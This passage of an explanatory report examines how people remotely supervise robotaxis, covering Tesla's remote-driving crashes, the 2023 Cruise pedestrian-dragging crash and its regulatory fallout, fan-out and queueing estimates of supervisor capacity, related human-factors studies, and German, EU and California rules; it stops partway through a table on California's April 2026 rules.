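A stopped robotaxi may need to move, for example because it is blocking a lane. Waymo's remote staff leave this to the car. They have a tool for moving it at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive the car. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, let its software decide whether to move the car, and in October 2023 one of its cars pulled over with a woman trapped underneath.

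### Tesla's steps from advice to remote driving

Tesla's March 26, 2026 letter to Senator Markey describes how remote staff escalate their involvement with a car. They watch a queue of requests from cars and riders, and can connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns them to it. They can then talk to the rider, advise the car or change its path. They can also send single commands, such as a short low-speed nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a system reboot.

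They may drive the car directly only if all of this fails. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive. A remote driver may take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla gives a slightly stricter rule, that direct control must start from a standstill. The car also limits acceleration, and checks the connection and its own condition before it accepts commands.

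These limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, but mistakes can still happen. If a remote driver takes 1 second to react and the signal delay is 0.3 seconds, a car braking hard needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 mph and about 7 metres from 10 mph, which is more than many narrow streets allow.

Tesla's list of checks doesn't mention obstacles in the car's path. If the automated driving system (ADS) continued to reject unsafe paths during remote driving, it could prevent some collisions, but it could also block the recovery, since a car may be stuck because the ADS has wrongly detected an obstacle. A compromise would be to let the remote driver override a rejection only at walking pace.

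Tesla left Markey's question about crashes unanswered, although two of its cars had already crashed under remote control by then.

### The monitors inside the cars

When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, it moved the human supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, according to Electrek. Jacobs, in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, says these safety monitors had a kill switch. They were on the loop, able to stop the car but not to drive it normally.

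Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitors were behind the wheel in the first two crashes under remote control. They were more likely in the passenger seat, because in both cases the monitor had requested remote help, and someone behind the wheel could have driven the car out without it.

Since January 22, 2026, some of the cars have carried no employee. Tesla had counted 3.1 million miles without one by October 18, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* mentions a monitor aboard a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in August. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla still needs a safety driver at the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area.

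Remote staff don't replace a monitor's supervision, because they wait for requests.

### Five crashes under remote control

By September 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote employee was driving. All five caused only minor damage, and none of the cars had a passenger. The last column of the table shows how far the car would travel during an assumed signal delay of 0.3 seconds.

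| Date and place | What the remote driver was doing | What the car hit | Speed | Distance in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that would not proceed | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping a stopped car along a street | A construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting a car out of a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 0.3 m |
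| August 2026, Dallas | Passing between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph | 0.05 m |
| August 2026, Austin | Driving along an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph | 0.13 m |

The evidence is better for the first three crashes than for the August ones. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's accounts of the two earliest crashes from the regulator's data, and *NHTSA SGO crash report* (Platform Aeronaut, 2026) does the same for the Houston crash. The accounts of the August crashes come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays Electrek's reading of the September data.

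A search of the data for remote drivers would have missed the early cases. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the January report lists the driver type as "None", although the written account describes a teleoperator taking control. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla labelled as remote operation, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Tesla also had its written accounts withheld from the public as confidential until May 2026.

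Signal delay could have mattered at 8 or 9 mph, but it is a poor explanation for the other three crashes. At 0.4 mph, the car moves 5 centimetres during a 0.3-second delay. The remote driver more likely misjudged the gap or couldn't see the side of the car well enough. Tesla describes the stump in Houston as hidden, so a driver might have hit it even with no delay.

The monitors did not prevent the first two crashes. In July 2025 the car crossed the street and mounted the kerb with a monitor aboard. At 8 mph it would have covered about 9 metres in the 2.5 seconds an attentive person might need to recognise the mistake and act.

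### Why the crashes give no rate

Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but successful recoveries do not produce crash reports. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* makes the same objection to treating the five cases as typical.

Calculating a crash rate for remote driving requires the number of takeovers, which Tesla doesn't publish. Suppose the three crashes from May onwards all happened during the 3.1 million miles without an employee aboard. If remote staff took over a car once every 1,000 miles, there were about 3,100 takeovers, and roughly one in 1,000 ended in a reported crash. If they took over once every 50,000 miles, there were 62 takeovers, and about one in 21 ended in a reported crash. Remote driving would be a reasonable way to recover cars at the first crash rate but a bad one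 at the second.

The regulator's data are not enough to settle this because companies do not have to report their fleet sizes or miles driven, and NHTSA does not adjust its crash counts for either, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order also sets a damage threshold for minor crashes, so some light contacts may not appear in the data.

Tesla had filed 36 robotaxi reports by September, so remote staff were driving in 14% of them. They surely drove much less than 14% of the miles. If their share was 0.1%, remote driving produced about 160 times as many reported crashes per mile as the rest of the service. This comparison is unfair in two ways. Many of the other reports describe stationary Teslas that someone else hit, and staff take over only in places the ADS could not handle. A mile of reversing out of dead ends is likely to involve more scrapes than a mile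 on ordinary streets, whoever is driving.

The ADS had trouble in tight places too. In seven of the 17 crashes that Alvarez lists up to March 2026, the ADS hit something by itself. In one, it reversed into an electrical pole after encountering a blocked alley.

The alternative to moving a stuck car remotely is usually to wait for an employee to arrive and drive it. The employee has a better view and no signal delay, but the car stays where it is in the meantime. On a dead-end road, waiting does little harm, so even a low chance of hitting a stump may not be worth taking. In fast traffic, moving the car sooner is worth a scraped bumper. Tesla could test this by publishing the outcome of every recovery, remote or local, along with the car's position when it got stuck.

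Tesla's safety totals do not separate the two. In July 2026, its AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Either Tesla didn't consider the Houston crash notable, or that car was not part of the unsupervised mileage. Tesla Mag reports that the totals published in October include crashes under remote control, but the headline figures count only injuries, airbag deployments, and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, so they would leave out a scraped SUV.

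### What delay does to a remote driver

The 300-millisecond figure that Markey's office cited comes from a simulator experiment. In *Teleoperation* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues had 28 people drive through several scenarios with different signal delays. A delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse. Varying delays did not consistently make it worse, which is surprising because drivers can adapt to a constant delay more easily than to a changing one.

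The experiment doesn't establish a safe limit. The participants were not professional remote drivers, who might improve with practice, and they could not hit a real person in a simulator. The effect also depends on the task, because a driver who creeps forward a metre at a time can stop and look after each movement, which isn't possible when steering round a bend at 30 mph.

A simple model shows why delay causes trouble. Suppose the car points slightly away from the intended direction, and the driver turns it back at a rate proportional to the error on the screen:

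*dθ*/*dt* = −*kθ*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *θ* is the error in the car's direction, *k* is how strongly the driver corrects it, and *τ* is the total delay, including the driver's own. The error fades without overshooting only if *kτ* is at most about 0.37. Above that value the car swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 the swings keep growing.

A driver who would correct about two thirds of an error in one second has a *k* of about 1. If that driver's own delay is 0.2 seconds, *kτ* is 0.2 and the car straightens smoothly. An extra 0.3 seconds of signal delay raises *kτ* to 0.5, and the car overshoots. The driver can prevent this by correcting about a quarter less strongly, but the car then stays off course for longer. At low speed the car doesn't travel far in that time, which is a good reason for Tesla's 10 mph limit.

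In a separate 2019 study, Neumeier and colleagues measured mobile connections over about 5,200 kilometres of driving. They concluded that remote driving was possible on the networks of the time, but that the connection varied too much to rely on remote driving everywhere. Tesla checks the connection before a takeover, which helps, but the connection can still deteriorate once the car is moving.

Prakash and colleagues (2022) later developed a display that compensates for the delay by shifting the delayed picture to show roughly what the camera should see now, given the car's movement. They tested it by comparing how far a remotely driven vehicle strayed from its path with and without the display. Such a display can't show a child who stepped into the road during the delay, because the camera captured the picture before the child stepped out.

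### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

In the Cruise crash, by contrast, no remote driver had control when the stopped car moved again. The main published accounts are Cruise's November 2023 recall filing and a January 2024 investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent.

At about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but was still travelling at about 19 mph when it hit her.

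| Time | What the Cruise car did | What remote staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Before the impact | Drove in the lane beside the Nissan | Nothing about the danger, as the car had not requested help |
| At the impact | Hit the woman, ran over her and braked to a stop | The car was about to alert them |
| Seconds later | Pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph, dragging her | Staff who connected recalled that the car was already pulling over |
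| About three minutes later | Stood still with the woman underneath | They received a 14-second video that ended before the dragging |

The car first stopped in a traffic lane. The ADS had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact to avoid obstructing traffic. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs, but the ADS did not keep track of her after the collision. It ended the manoeuvre because it detected a slipping wheel, not because it had recognised that someone was under the car.

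Pulling over is often the right choice after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash. But a minimal risk condition describes where the car ends up, and in San Francisco the danger came from moving it there. The move exposed a trapped person to severe injury, while staying in the lane would have exposed the car to slow city traffic for a few minutes. The ADS could choose between those risks only if it had detected where she was.

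Cruise later estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes cover enough miles to encounter such a collision, so engineers have to anticipate it.

### Whether a remote person could have prevented the dragging

If the car accelerated steadily to 7 mph and then slowed at the same rate, it took about 3.9 seconds to cover the 20 feet. If a remote supervisor had been watching with a stop button, the stop command would have reached the car 2.8 seconds after it began to pull forward, using the reaction time and signal delay assumed earlier. The car would already have travelled about 17 of the 20 feet.

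A supervisor who reacted to the first impact instead would have had slightly more time and might have kept the car from moving off. Cruise did not have that kind of supervision. Its remote staff provided help when the car requested it, and by the time they saw the scene, the car's software had already determined its next action, so a faster connection would have made little difference.

A remote person could have prevented the dragging if the car had stayed still until someone approved the movement. Requiring this approval would be human-in-the-loop control for a single decision. It removes the time pressure because the harm can't begin before the person answers. Cognicept applies a similar rule to warehouse robots that have tipped over.

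The person also needs to see where the pedestrian is. Someone with only a forward view might have seen an empty road and approved the pull-over, much as an agent wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus's signals were off. After a collision with a pedestrian, it is safest to keep the car still unless somebody can establish where the pedestrian is. Staying still is risky on a freeway, where another vehicle may hit the stopped car within seconds, but even there, moving is safe only if nobody is under the car.

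### How regulators responded

The day after the crash, Cruise met state and federal officials. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, yet company representatives did not mention it. They had planned to show it in a video of the crash, but connection problems disrupted playback in some meetings. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part before the car pulled over, which Cruise disputed.

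On October 24, 2023, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after this kind of collision.

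The later penalties were for Cruise's reporting. In June 2024, Cruise agreed to pay California's utilities regulator $112,500. That September, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

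## How many machines one person can supervise

In 2023 Cruise had about one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo's figures from February 2026 work out to about 43 cars per agent. Companies want each agent to cover more cars because that lowers the cost of a ride. The maximum number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long a machine can work without help and how much of the person's time it takes when it needs help.

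### The fan-out estimate

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University called the number of robots one person can operate at once "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

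A robot that alternates between the two takes up a share of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of both. The largest number of such shares that fit into one person's time is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain why the formula for how many robots one person can supervise includes a "plus one". While one robot works alone, the person can help as many others as there are interactions that fit into its neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention. The "plus one" counts the robot working alone.

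If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of help, its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 600/30 + 1 = 21. A remotely driven forklift has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is 1. That is why Phantom Auto needed one driver for every moving forklift.

The formula can also test a company's claim. Plus One Robotics says that one crew chief can handle 20 or more picking robots and usually answers in about six seconds. For one person to handle 20 robots, each robot has to work alone for at least 19 × 6 = 114 seconds between requests. At 600 picks an hour, that is 19 picks, so at most about 5% of picks can need help. In the company's case study, 64% of cycles triggered a request. At that rate and the same speed, one person could have kept up with only two robots.

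Fan-out can rise while a system's performance gets worse. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also reduces the work the robot gets done. Neglect time also depends on the standard of performance. If a company lets its cars block a lane for five minutes instead of one, each car can go longer without help and the ratio of cars to supervisors rises, but the service gets worse. A ratio therefore means little unless the company also publishes how long its machines wait for help.

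The formula assumes identical robots that work independently. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help the rest of the team. The test is stricter than necessary if the person can help an urgent robot first, but it shows how one unreliable robot can limit a whole fleet. Suppose 20 robots each need 30 seconds of help about every 10 minutes, and a new robot can work alone for only 2 minutes. Helping the other 20 takes 10 minutes, so the new robot would stand idle for most of that time if it had to wait its turn.

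Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Each time a person switches to another robot, they have to work out where it is, what is around it and what went wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Software can save the person from searching by choosing which robot to show next, but the person may then take longer to understand why that robot needs attention. If the software always picks the robot making the least progress, it may also keep showing one with a broken wheel that nobody can fix remotely.

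### What waiting does to the estimate

The fan-out formula describes a person who notices every problem at once and never has two at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting per interaction, the earlier example gives 600/(30 + 60) + 1 = 7.7, so one person can supervise 7 machines instead of 21.

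Machines wait mainly because the person is busy with another machine or has not noticed the problem. The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, but they affect capacity differently. If the person sits idle for a minute without noticing a stuck robot, that minute is lost and belongs in the calculation. If the person spends the minute helping another robot, the formula counts it twice, once as that robot's interaction and once as the stuck robot's wait. The result of 7 is right for unnoticed problems but too low for queues, though a robot in a queue is still not working.

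Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulated military mission. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones through two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew by themselves, while the participants changed plans when something unexpected happened. Three people worked with each of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the software did |
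|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a text table |
| Passive | Showed the same schedule as a timeline |
| Active | Also pointed out busy periods and suggested changes |
| Superactive | Armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds |

The superactive version corresponds to level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the person is on the loop. In the other versions, the person stayed in the loop for arming and firing.

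Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including all waiting lowered the estimated fan-out (the number of machines one person can supervise) by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop came with the superactive version, which was the most automated.

The active version increased waiting times in the busier session, although it was meant to help. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule after the software flagged problems with it, and they missed drones that needed attention. With only three people per version, one or two unusual participants could have produced this result. It is still a plausible warning for fleet operators, because a screen full of suggestions competes with the machines for the supervisor's attention.

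Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula assumes they are busy all the time. A 70% limit reduces the original 21 machines to 14, before accounting for waiting time.

### Watching several vehicles

The closest test of on-the-loop supervision of road vehicles comes from Coventry University in England. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a study in which 24 people watched simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes per fleet. A large screen showed a video from every vehicle, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a short message with its reason for stopping. Participants had to decide whether a vehicle was stuck and, if so, assign it to another remote operator. They could not drive the vehicles themselves.

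People monitoring self-driving vehicles did best with about five, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). Performance held steady up to seven vehicles and fell considerably at nine. With three, some people intervened too often. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond.

This limit is much lower than the fan-out formula predicts. Each vehicle had a problem that might need help about once every 10 minutes. If each problem took 13 seconds of attention, the formula would give 600/13 + 1, or 47 vehicles. That number is too high because the formula includes only the time spent on problems. A supervisor also has to keep checking the vehicles that are working normally and assess many stops at traffic lights or in congestion that turn out to be harmless. On-request assistance removes most of that checking, so Waymo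 can have many more cars per person than a control room where people watch every car.

Coventry University concluded that one person can "safely" monitor up to five vehicles, but the vehicles in its experiment had already stopped, so it did not test whether supervision prevents crashes. A supervisor who takes 13 seconds to respond could not prevent a collision, even with five vehicles, because a car at 35 mph travels about 200 metres in that time.

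The participants relied heavily on the vehicles' help requests. They helped 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. Many of the stops without a request needed no help, so the 94% figure doesn't show that participants missed a lot of problems. But it raises the question of how often they would notice a vehicle that needed help and failed to request it.

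Bogg and Birrell also tested an amber border that appeared around a vehicle's video after the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. Without the border, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, and over half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. The border seems to have reassured people that the vehicle had detected that it was stationary. However, the stop without a border was always a vehicle's last event in the trial, so its timing may have contributed to the difference.

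Unnecessary interventions reduce the number of machines one person can supervise. If each car needs help once an hour but a nervous supervisor steps in three times an hour per car, that supervisor can cover roughly a third as many cars.

### Interruptions

Supervisors in a real control room also answer messages and deal with faults while they watch the machines. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues at the University of Waterloo studied such interruptions in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*. They divided 39 people into two groups. One group watched recorded videos from four mobile robots moving through a building, and the other watched videos from nine. Participants had to report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or turned from side to side without advancing.

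Each person did this for two minutes under three conditions. In one, nothing interrupted them. In another, they occasionally had to answer questions about a faulty robot, and in the third, they had to retype a message to a colleague.

The number of robots made a large difference. Most people with four robots reported more than 70% of the faults, while people with nine reported a smaller share and took longer. Neither type of interruption significantly changed these results, but both made the work feel harder, and the unrelated messages did so more.

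Interruptions can still leave a failed robot waiting. If a robot failed while a participant was typing a message, the researchers started timing the response only when the participant returned to the monitoring screen. The experiment therefore shows that people who came back from an interruption responded about as quickly as before. The measured times exclude the wait during the interruption, which was 20 seconds for a robot that failed at the start of a 20-second message.

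The robots in this study were also far less reliable than a commercial fleet. Each was faulty almost 30% of the time, so a person with nine robots faced two or three faulty ones at any moment. Real supervisors, by contrast, may wait hours for a problem. The two-minute tasks at Waterloo and the 15-minute ones at Coventry were too short to reveal the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found after half an hour. Five vehicles may be too many for a supervisor who has had no problems to handle since the shift began.

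Training could raise the limit. The participants in both experiments had little or no experience with this work, and inexperienced people may step in too soon. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a single simulated robot as it explored four tunnels, in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Novices intervened significantly earlier than people who knew more about robots, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical test treats the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the result agrees with Olsen and Goodrich's observation that people who do not trust a robot neglect it for less time.

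### Separating the watcher from the helper

Dahiya and colleagues suggest giving monitoring and fault correction to different people. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) describe a control centre organised this way, in which a fleet manager watches many vehicles and passes problems to a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. The paper cites an argument by Dix and colleagues that one person cannot do both jobs at once, because each requires a different picture of the situation. For example, someone guiding a car around a fallen tree is no longer watching the other cars.

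A ratio that counts only the people watching or only the people helping is misleading. Suppose a fleet of 100 cars has one watcher for every five cars, as the Coventry result suggests, and each car needs help every 10 minutes, as in that experiment. If each problem takes a remote operator 2 minutes, the fleet needs 20 watchers and another 20 people who are busy helping at any moment. The company could advertise five cars per watcher, but it would have 2.5 cars per person on duty.

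### Several requests at once

With on-request assistance, the limit depends more on how quickly a person can answer. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had participants handle simultaneous requests for help from up to four simulated cars. Each car had reached road works on a three-lane road and could not plan its own way past them. Participants had 120 seconds to guide all the cars through, one at a time.

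The 23 participants tried three ways of giving directions. They drew a path with the mouse, placed a series of points for the car to connect, or chose one of several paths that the car suggested.

| Method | Minimum number of inputs per car at the default zoom | Perceived workload (20-point scale) | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a path | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |
| Placing points | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
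| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |

People missed more requests as the number of cars grew, and the increase was by far the steepest when they had to draw paths. Cars waited the least when people chose from suggested paths. A good suggestion increases fan-out by shortening the interaction, since the car has already done most of the planning. A better car therefore raises capacity both by needing help less often and by making requests that are quicker to answer.

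The experiment favoured suggested paths, however, because at least one of them was always suitable. A real car may ask for help because it can't find a good path. Colley and colleagues therefore recommend letting people place points when the suggestions are wrong. The experiment also left out signal delay, and its participants were 24 on average and played video games for about 13 hours a week, so the results are probably close to the best that untrained people can do.

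Perceived workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues consider one to three simultaneous requests appropriate, and narrow this to two, saying that participants were most satisfied with two. This seems mistaken, because lower scores on their satisfaction scale are better, and the average they report for two requests (0.47) is worse than the average for one (−0.86). The evidence on missed requests and waiting also favours one request at a time, which is how Waymo assigns them.

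### Ratios that companies have reported

Cruise's disclosures are old but unusually specific. In November 2023, after the company had taken its driverless cars off the road, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they assisted the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. He said the mileage figure measured how often a car opened a session, and that the car resolved many of these sessions before a person looked. Cruise put the interval between sessions at 4 to 5 miles.

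If a car takes up 2% to 4% of a person's time, its fan-out is between 25 and 50. At Cruise's ratio of one assistant to 15 to 20 cars, assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time. The low end of that range leaves spare capacity, but the high end is above the 70% at which performance tends to fall.

The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle includes many other jobs and presumably every shift, while the figure of 15 to 20 vehicles per assistant covers only assistants on duty, so the two are compatible. Filling one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so 20 vehicles per assistant on duty means at most five vehicles per assistant employed.

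The ratios reported for Chinese robotaxi companies vary widely. Press reports from Wuhan in 2024 described one remote operator for about three of Baidu's cars, which matches the minimum staffing in a national guideline. In 2025 its rival Pony.ai cited one remote assistant for about 20 cars and a goal of 30 by the end of the year. With 30 cars, an assistant would be busy less than 70% of the time only if each car took up no more than 2.3% of that time, which is near the bottom of Cruise's range. The two companies' ratios may also describe different jobs, because watching three cars is not the same work as answering requests from 30. No company has published the waiting times that would show whether its ratio was adequate.

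### Why averages fail

Staff who are busy for 70% of the time seem to have plenty of spare capacity, but requests do not arrive evenly. Two cars sometimes ask within the same few seconds, and one has to wait. If requests arrive independently and at random, and answer times vary widely around an average of *s*, the average wait for one person is

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the person is busy. As *u* rises, the wait grows slowly at first and then very fast. The table assumes an average answer time of 30 seconds and compares one person with a pool of ten who share all requests from a fleet ten times as large.

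| Share of time busy | Average wait, one person | Average wait, pool of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | 0.2 s |
| 70% | 70 s | 2 s |
| 90% | 270 s | 20 s |
| 95% | 570 s | 50 s |

In each row, both arrangements have the same number of cars per person, but the waits differ greatly. In a pool, a car waits only if all ten people are busy. This is a strong argument for sending each request to whoever is free, as Waymo does, rather than giving each person a fixed group of cars. For the same reason, a small company needs more staff per car than a large one to answer equally fast.

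A pool of supervisors helps only if the cars' problems are unrelated. When the same event stops many cars, they all need help at once, and adding people to the pool brings only a proportional improvement.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

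Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Each one takes a few seconds of staff time, so they can overwhelm the staff when hundreds of signals fail at once.

Waymo's later figures were 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty. If half the fleet asked for help at once and each request took 2 minutes, the agents would have 3,000 minutes of work, enough to keep all 70 busy for about 43 minutes. The average car would wait about 20 minutes before an agent looked at it. The 1,500 simultaneous requests and the 2 minutes are assumptions, and only part of Waymo's fleet was in San Francisco. On an ordinary day, at the earlier example's rate of one request per 100 miles, the same agents would be busy only about 3% of the time.

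Clearing the first 1,500 requests might not end the backlog, because each car soon reaches another dark signal. If a car can drive for 10 minutes before it needs help again and each request takes an agent 2 minutes, the fan-out is 6 cars per agent. The 70 agents could then keep only 420 cars moving. A power cut reduces the neglect time of every car in the area at once, so a ratio of cars to agents that was manageable in the morning can be far too high by the afternoon.

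Hiring twice as many agents would be expensive, and they would still need 21 minutes to handle the 1,500 requests and have even less to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests works better. With a tenth as many requests, the original 70 agents would finish in less than 5 minutes. Waymo chose this approach and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

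The change also removes a human check, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions on their own. A company could keep the check and still save time by applying one answer to every car waiting at the same junction. But a wrong answer would then send all of them forward, while the agent's mistake about the school bus in Austin affected one car.

### Cars that cooperate

Hickert, Li and Wu, in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, propose another way to reduce the need for human supervisors. They ask whether a fleet of imperfect automated cars can operate with fewer than one supervisor per car, and examine merging into traffic as an example. Merging is risky partly because the merging car can't reliably predict what the driver behind it will do. If the car behind is also automated, it can hold back and leave a gap, so a person no longer needs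 to watch that merge.

One method for supervising automated cars calculates conservatively where the surrounding vehicles could go, and calls for a supervisor only when it can't rule out a conflict. In mathematical analysis and traffic simulations, the total supervision time grew more slowly than the number of automated cars.

As a simplified example, suppose a share *p* of all cars are automated, and a merge needs supervision only if the merging car is automated and the next car is not. The share of merges that need supervision is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 9% when one car in ten is automated and 25% when half are, so five times as many automated cars need less than three times as much supervision. When nine cars in ten are automated, the share falls back to 9%.

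The argument depends on cars from different companies cooperating reliably. Another car can open a gap in traffic, but it can't resolve a dark traffic light, a closed freeway lane or a school bus. Cooperation also doesn't help with failures that the cars have in common. In a power cut, a street with more automated cars produces more requests for help, and each car that stops to wait for an answer can block the ones behind it.

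## What the law requires of a remote supervisor

The laws on driverless vehicles in Germany, California and Britain don't set how many vehicles one person may supervise. They also define a driverless vehicle partly by the absence of a human on the loop. German law requires that the vehicle can drive without permanent monitoring, and California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* uses a similar definition. In Britain, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Cars that a company's staff watched and braked remotely would fall outside the British definition, even if this supervision made them safer.

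### Germany's technical supervisor

In July 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it during a trip and approve manoeuvres for it.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and the data needed to assess it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and traffic safety is not at risk. The supervisor is in the loop for that decision, because the vehicle stays where it is until someone approves. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

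The supervisor's other duties also begin with a signal from the vehicle. When the vehicle signals that it needs to be deactivated, the supervisor must deactivate it at once. When it has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers. In Koopman's terms, the technical supervisor is a decider, despite the title. If a vehicle drove into a closed road without signalling a problem, a supervisor who was not watching would not have breached any duty to watch.

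A 2022 ordinance requires technical supervisors to have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, a driving licence, and training on the vehicle. An engineering qualification probably helps a supervisor more in dealing with a faulty sensor than in judging whether a bus's lights are flashing.

Under German law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for up to €10 million per accident for injuries, even if it did nothing wrong. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers the technical supervisor. The law presumes that a driver involved in an accident was at fault, but a technical supervisor is not a driver, so an injured person who sues the supervisor has to prove negligence.

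Since December 1, 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas for a five-year trial period. The remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's duties and liability. EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles separate this role from that of a remote intervention operator, who "shall not drive" the vehicle, according to the French Ministry for Transportation. Tesla's practice of letting the same staff advise a car and then steer it would not fit the operator's role.

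Under the EU rules, the ADS may resume normal operation after an accident only once its own checks or a person has confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe state. This rule might not have kept the Cruise car still after its crash, because the system's own checks can be enough and the car's software had not detected the woman underneath. The approval process must also consider the remote operator's mistakes and absence.

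### California's rules of April 2026

California adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. They treat remote advice and remote driving as separate jobs:

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Gives information, advice or new goals, and can tell the vehicle to stop | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time |
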